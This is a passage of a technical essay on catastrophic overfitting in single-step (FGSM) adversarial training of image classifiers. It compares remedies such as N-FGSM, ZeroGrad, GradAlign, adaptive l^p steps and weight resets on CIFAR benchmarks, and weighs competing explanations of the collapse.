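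A higher PR1 does not make the attack better, because the lemma is about the angle between the noisy step and the noisy gradient. Of all sign vectors, sign(g) makes the smallest angle with g, so noise can never bring the step closer to the original gradient. In the Laplace example, noise widens the angle between the step and the original gradient from 45° to about 51°.

The lemma also doesn't cover N-FGSM, which adds noise to the pixels. Mehouachi and Jabari note that this noise reaches the gradient through the network and may not be independent and uniform there. In logistic regression, for instance, it doesn't change the gradient's direction, so PR1 stays the same. Measuring PR1 at x and x + η during N-FGSM training would show whether the noise spreads the gradient in practice.

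### Dropping small entries instead of shrinking them

ZeroGrad sets the smallest entries of each gradient to zero and takes the sign of the rest. For the gradient (4, 2, 1, 0.1), zeroing the last entry gives the step (ε, ε, ε, 0), which is 28° from the gradient, compared with 39° for FGSM's step.

Lowering p also reduces the influence of small gradient entries, but at high p the effect is much weaker than ZeroGrad's. At p = 32, an entry a tenth as large as another still moves its pixel 93% as far. Mehouachi and Jabari compare the two methods because both filter small entries. The methods differ most when a small entry has an unreliable sign, because ZeroGrad ignores the entry while a high-p step still moves its pixel almost the full distance.

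This difference makes ZeroGrad a useful test of the angle explanation. The table compares four steps for a Gaussian gradient with 3,072 entries. Each step is 0.77 times as long as the FGSM step and lies inside the l-infinity cube.

| Step | Angle to the gradient | Rise in linearized loss, relative to FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM on a random 59% of coordinates | 52° | 59% |
| Shortened FGSM | 37° | 77% |
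| p = 32 | 35° | 79% |
| ZeroGrad, dropping the smallest 41% | 26° | 87% |

When ZeroGrad and p = 32 shorten the step equally, ZeroGrad turns it by 11° and p = 32 turns it by less than 2°. If the angle matters, ZeroGrad should remain stable at radii where an equally shortened FGSM step fails. Comparing training with ZeroGrad to training with that shortened FGSM step would be cleaner than comparing p = 32 to ordinary FGSM.

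In existing results, ZeroGrad is often stable but not especially robust. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, whose experiments include CIFAR-10 training at 16/255, ZeroGrad stayed stable in all three runs but ended with only 10.87% accuracy under AutoAttack. De Jorge and colleagues also avoided catastrophic overfitting with ZeroGrad, but they had to choose what share of gradient entries to drop for each radius, and it was much less robust than N-FGSM at large radii.

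### Keeping the gradient's direction constant

GradAlign changes the network rather than the attack. It adds λ · (1 − gradient alignment) to the training loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty depends only on changes in the gradient's direction, not on its length.

In the fixed-point view, an l2 attack is finished after one step if the gradient points in the same direction before and after the step. FGSM only requires that no gradient entry change sign, since the perturbation then stays the same. GradAlign encourages both conditions but guarantees neither, because it checks the gradient at random points rather than at the end of the attack. Mehouachi and Jabari describe GradAlign as improving the starting point of their iteration.

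The penalty does not directly act on gradient concentration, since gradients can be perfectly aligned even when one pixel dominates them all.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used GradAlign to train on FGSM steps of 24/255 and 32/255 without a collapse. The 32/255 step is four times as long as the step that makes plain FGSM collapse on CIFAR-10, in the same norm. This is strong evidence that a long sign step is safe if the gradient keeps its direction. They also saw no collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs.

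Other groups had less success with GradAlign. It collapsed in all three runs at 16/255 in the experiments where ZeroGrad remained stable. De Jorge and colleagues found no competitive setting for GradAlign on SVHN with a WideResNet at 6/255 or more. These failures could reflect a poorly chosen λ, but they show that the method needs tuning.

GradAlign is also slow. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small images, Pan and Yao measured training times of 35,944 seconds for GradAlign, 28,575 for multi-step PGD, which GradAlign is meant to replace, and 8,109 for plain FGSM.

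### Changing the length for each image

*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* makes each image's step size inversely proportional to its gradient norm. This choice is based on the finding that images with large gradients collapse first. The direction of the step stays the same.

Like the adaptive step size, the adaptive norm chooses a different step for each image, but it responds to how concentrated the gradient is rather than to its overall scale. If every entry of an image's gradient doubles, the adaptive step size halves the step, while the adaptive norm leaves it unchanged. If the gradient becomes more concentrated but keeps its l2 length, the adaptive norm can change both the length and the direction of the step.

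The two ideas suggest a control for the adaptive norm. For each image, we could compute the adaptive l^p step, record its l2 length, and train on an FGSM step of that length instead. If this version were equally stable, the adaptive norm's stability would come from the choice of length.

### Resetting the weights

Pan intervenes after the attack has begun to fail. Many training protocols keep a running average of the weights, in which recent batches count most. In plain FGSM training, Pan found that the averaged network kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 while the accuracy of the current weights collapsed. Pan therefore replaces the current weights with the average when validation accuracy drops by more than 8 points.

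The rule allows at most five resets per run, at least three epochs apart. It requires no attacks beyond the FastAT protocol's validation checks.

Pan applies the rule to a method that is strong even without resets. The method starts each attack from random noise of ±0.5ε per pixel value, takes one sign step, and clips the result to the cube. Its loss combines the ordinary loss on clean images with two penalties on the difference between clean and attacked outputs. One penalty is the squared distance for each image, and the other is the nuclear norm over the whole batch.

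Without resets, this method collapsed on two of four CIFAR-10 seeds. With resets, none of the four collapsed, and the average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. But the reset rule fired on only one seed. The other seed that had collapsed stayed robust without a reset, so the rule can't explain that difference. The runs may have differed by chance.

The evidence that the reset itself helped is stronger for the seed where the rule fired. A single reset at a fixed epoch, without any detector, saved the same seed and gave 49.99% accuracy. Switching to a different loss on detection gave only 7.05%.

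Resets barely helped plain FGSM, which reached 38.34% under AutoAttack with them. The averaged network also loses robustness eventually, so repeated resets return to a network that is getting worse. The full method's high score therefore comes mainly from its penalties. The two seeds that trained successfully without resets averaged 50.67%.

### Scores and costs on one benchmark

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and training time relative to FGSM. Most of the scores come from Pan and Yao's benchmark. Mehouachi and Jabari tested the adaptive norm under the same protocol, as Pan did weight resets. I estimated the last method's relative time from its reported 1.05 hours per run.

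| Method | What it changes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | – | 37.28% | 16.62% | 1.00 |
| ZeroGrad | Small gradient entries | 45.94% | 25.00% | 0.96 |
| Adaptive norm | Order p for each image | 46.77% | 24.27% | 1.02 |
| N-FGSM | Starting point | 47.77% | 24.86% | 0.97 |
| GradAlign | Gradient alignment | 47.99% | 25.37% | 2.81 |
| LIET | Starting point and output consistency | 49.99% | 26.64% | 1.31 |
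| NuAT | Output consistency | 50.10% | 14.41% | 1.47 |
| Weight resets with output penalties | Outputs and weights | 50.45% | 27.15% | about 1.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the adaptive norm scores higher than ZeroGrad and lower than N-FGSM. Its lead over ZeroGrad is uncertain, because ZeroGrad's score has a standard deviation of 2.19 points over three seeds. N-FGSM and GradAlign differ by only 0.2 points, which is also well within the variation between seeds, but GradAlign takes almost three times as long.

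ZeroGrad, the adaptive norm and N-FGSM change only the training perturbation, and their scores are within two points of each other. The methods near 50% also penalize the network for giving different outputs on two versions of an image. Adding such a penalty and a noisy start to the adaptive norm raised its score to nearly the same level. At this radius, the penalty seems to matter more than the choice among these three perturbations.

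A penalty can also fail on CIFAR-100. NuAT's score drops from near the top to below that of plain FGSM, and Pan found that a strong nuclear-norm penalty caused the same failure in the weight-reset method. With a weaker penalty, that method reached the highest score in the table, although the reset rule never fired on CIFAR-100.

Different kinds of remedies can also work together. At 10/255 on CIFAR-10, de Jorge and colleagues measured 41.56% accuracy under PGD-50-10 for N-FGSM and 43.34% for GAT, a method with an output penalty. Combining N-FGSM with GAT's penalty gave 44.97%.

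### Local non-linearity and the single filter

The success of GradAlign suggests that local non-linearity is a cause of the collapse. The edge-detecting filter in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network shows how this non-linearity can arise. On a clean image, the filter's output was negative at most positions, and the ReLU set these outputs to zero. A little noise pushed nearly half of them above zero.

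The gradient passes only through active positions, so it changes sharply when new ones switch on. If all positions have equal outgoing weights, a network with one filter has a gradient alignment of

cos = s_both / √(s_clean · s_noisy)

where s_clean and s_noisy are the shares of positions active before and after the noise, and s_both is the share active in both cases. If 2% are active before and 50% after, the cosine is at most 0.2. A step based on the first gradient ignores almost everything that determines the second.

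Setting this filter to zero restored most of the lost alignment, which identifies the source of the non-linearity in this network. But the intervention came after the collapse and doesn't show what made the filter grow.

The same filter could also concentrate the gradient. If it dominates the network and is active in only 2% of the image patches, most of the clean image's gradient comes from those patches. A low PR1 would then be a by-product of the filter that makes the loss non-linear. This is an inference from the network's structure, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not measure PR1.

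In deep networks, the damage seems to be spread more widely across the weights. When Pan restored the 20% of a collapsed ResNet-18's weight tensors that accounted for most of the change, robust accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

### Perturbations that reveal the label

A different explanation is that the network learns to infer the correct class from the perturbation, in which case the attack helps it classify the image. This is possible because FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, so the step can carry information about that label.

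*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor attack, in which a small pattern added to an image activates a separate pathway in the network. The paper tests the idea by averaging the FGSM sign vectors for each class and adding a loss term meant to push new sign vectors away from their class average. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, random-start FGSM ended with 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack without this term and 14.76% with it, and the run with the term did not collapse.

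This intervention supports the label explanation but doesn't rule out others, because the extra term may also change the curvature of the loss. It is also unclear from the equations how the term affects the weights, since the sign function's derivative is zero almost everywhere.

Other evidence in the paper is mixed. The perturbations for different classes formed separate groups in a healthy network, but the groups overlapped almost completely after the collapse. This is surprising if the perturbations now reveal the class. The paper's explanation is that the label information is only a weak component, hidden among patterns the classes share.

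The paper also found unusually large weights in collapsed networks. Penalizing weights whose magnitude was far from their layer's average kept all three random-start runs stable at 16/255, while ordinary l2 regularization did not. These outliers fit the backdoor explanation, but they resemble the growing edge filter in the four-filter network too, so both explanations may describe the same change in the weights.

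Under the label explanation, noise works by hiding the pattern. The paper reports a related result for "unlearnable" datasets, whose creators add label-revealing perturbations to every image so that networks learn the perturbations instead of the content. When the perturbations were made separately for each image, a network trained on such a dataset classified only 13.58% of clean images correctly. Adding random noise to the training images raised this to 94.22%. N-FGSM might work similarly, although adversarial training differs from training on a fixed set of altered images.

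### Weight drift that the loss barely registers

Pan describes the collapse as a movement of the weights. The training loss hardly changes between the robust and the collapsed weights, so training does little to move them back.

A flat loss better explains why a collapse can persist than why one begins. It lets the weights drift in many directions, not all of which necessarily destroy robustness. Pan's plain FGSM runs all collapsed within three epochs of each other, which suggests a consistent bias toward collapse rather than random drift alone. Pan also argues that plain FGSM has such a bias, and uses it to explain why resets cannot save the method.

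The account is compatible with local non-linearity. Pan measures the training loss under a single-step attack. If that attack misses the harmful perturbations nearby, the loss can stay flat while robustness disappears.

### What a different norm should do

The explanations make different predictions when the norm changes and the step's length does not.

| Explanation | Lower p at the same ε | l2 step as long as the FGSM step |
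|---|---|---|
| Gradient concentration | Helps, because the step follows the gradient more closely | Helps for the same reason |
| Local non-linearity | Helps, because the step is shorter | Helps only if the gradient turns less along this path |
| Label-revealing perturbations | Helps if the pattern becomes harder to recognize | Little help if the pattern is equally recognizable |
| Weight drift | Helps if the new attack makes the loss register the drift | Helps under the same condition |

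Under all four explanations, a lower p can help at a fixed ε, so the fixed-norm and adaptive-norm experiments can't distinguish between them, though the length-matched training runs proposed earlier could.

A test on Pan's saved weights would take less compute because it needs no new training. We could move along the line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones and compute the loss under l^p steps of several orders and under FGSM steps of the same lengths. If the loss rose under the l^p steps but stayed flat under the FGSM steps, the direction of the l^p steps would give training a signal that FGSM lacks. If it rose equally under both, the shorter length would be enough to provide that signal. The second result seems more likely for orders near 32, because shortened FGSM steps already expose a collapsed network and the two directions are almost the same.

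So far, experiments show only that gradient concentration accompanies the collapse. Mehouachi and Jabari write in their supplement that the changes in concentration "appear to coincide" with it. Lowering p does not test whether concentration causes the collapse either, because it changes the attack step directly and the network's gradient only in response.

A direct test would change how concentrated the gradients are during FGSM training. One group of networks could be trained with a penalty that keeps PR1 high and another with a penalty that lowers it, using the same step for both. Gradient alignment would have to stay similar across the groups, or the penalty might work the same way as GradAlign. An easier test would be to log PR1 in stable N-FGSM and GradAlign runs. If PR1 fell as low there as it does in a collapse, that would rule out the claim that concentrated gradients combined with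 a full sign step are enough to cause collapse.
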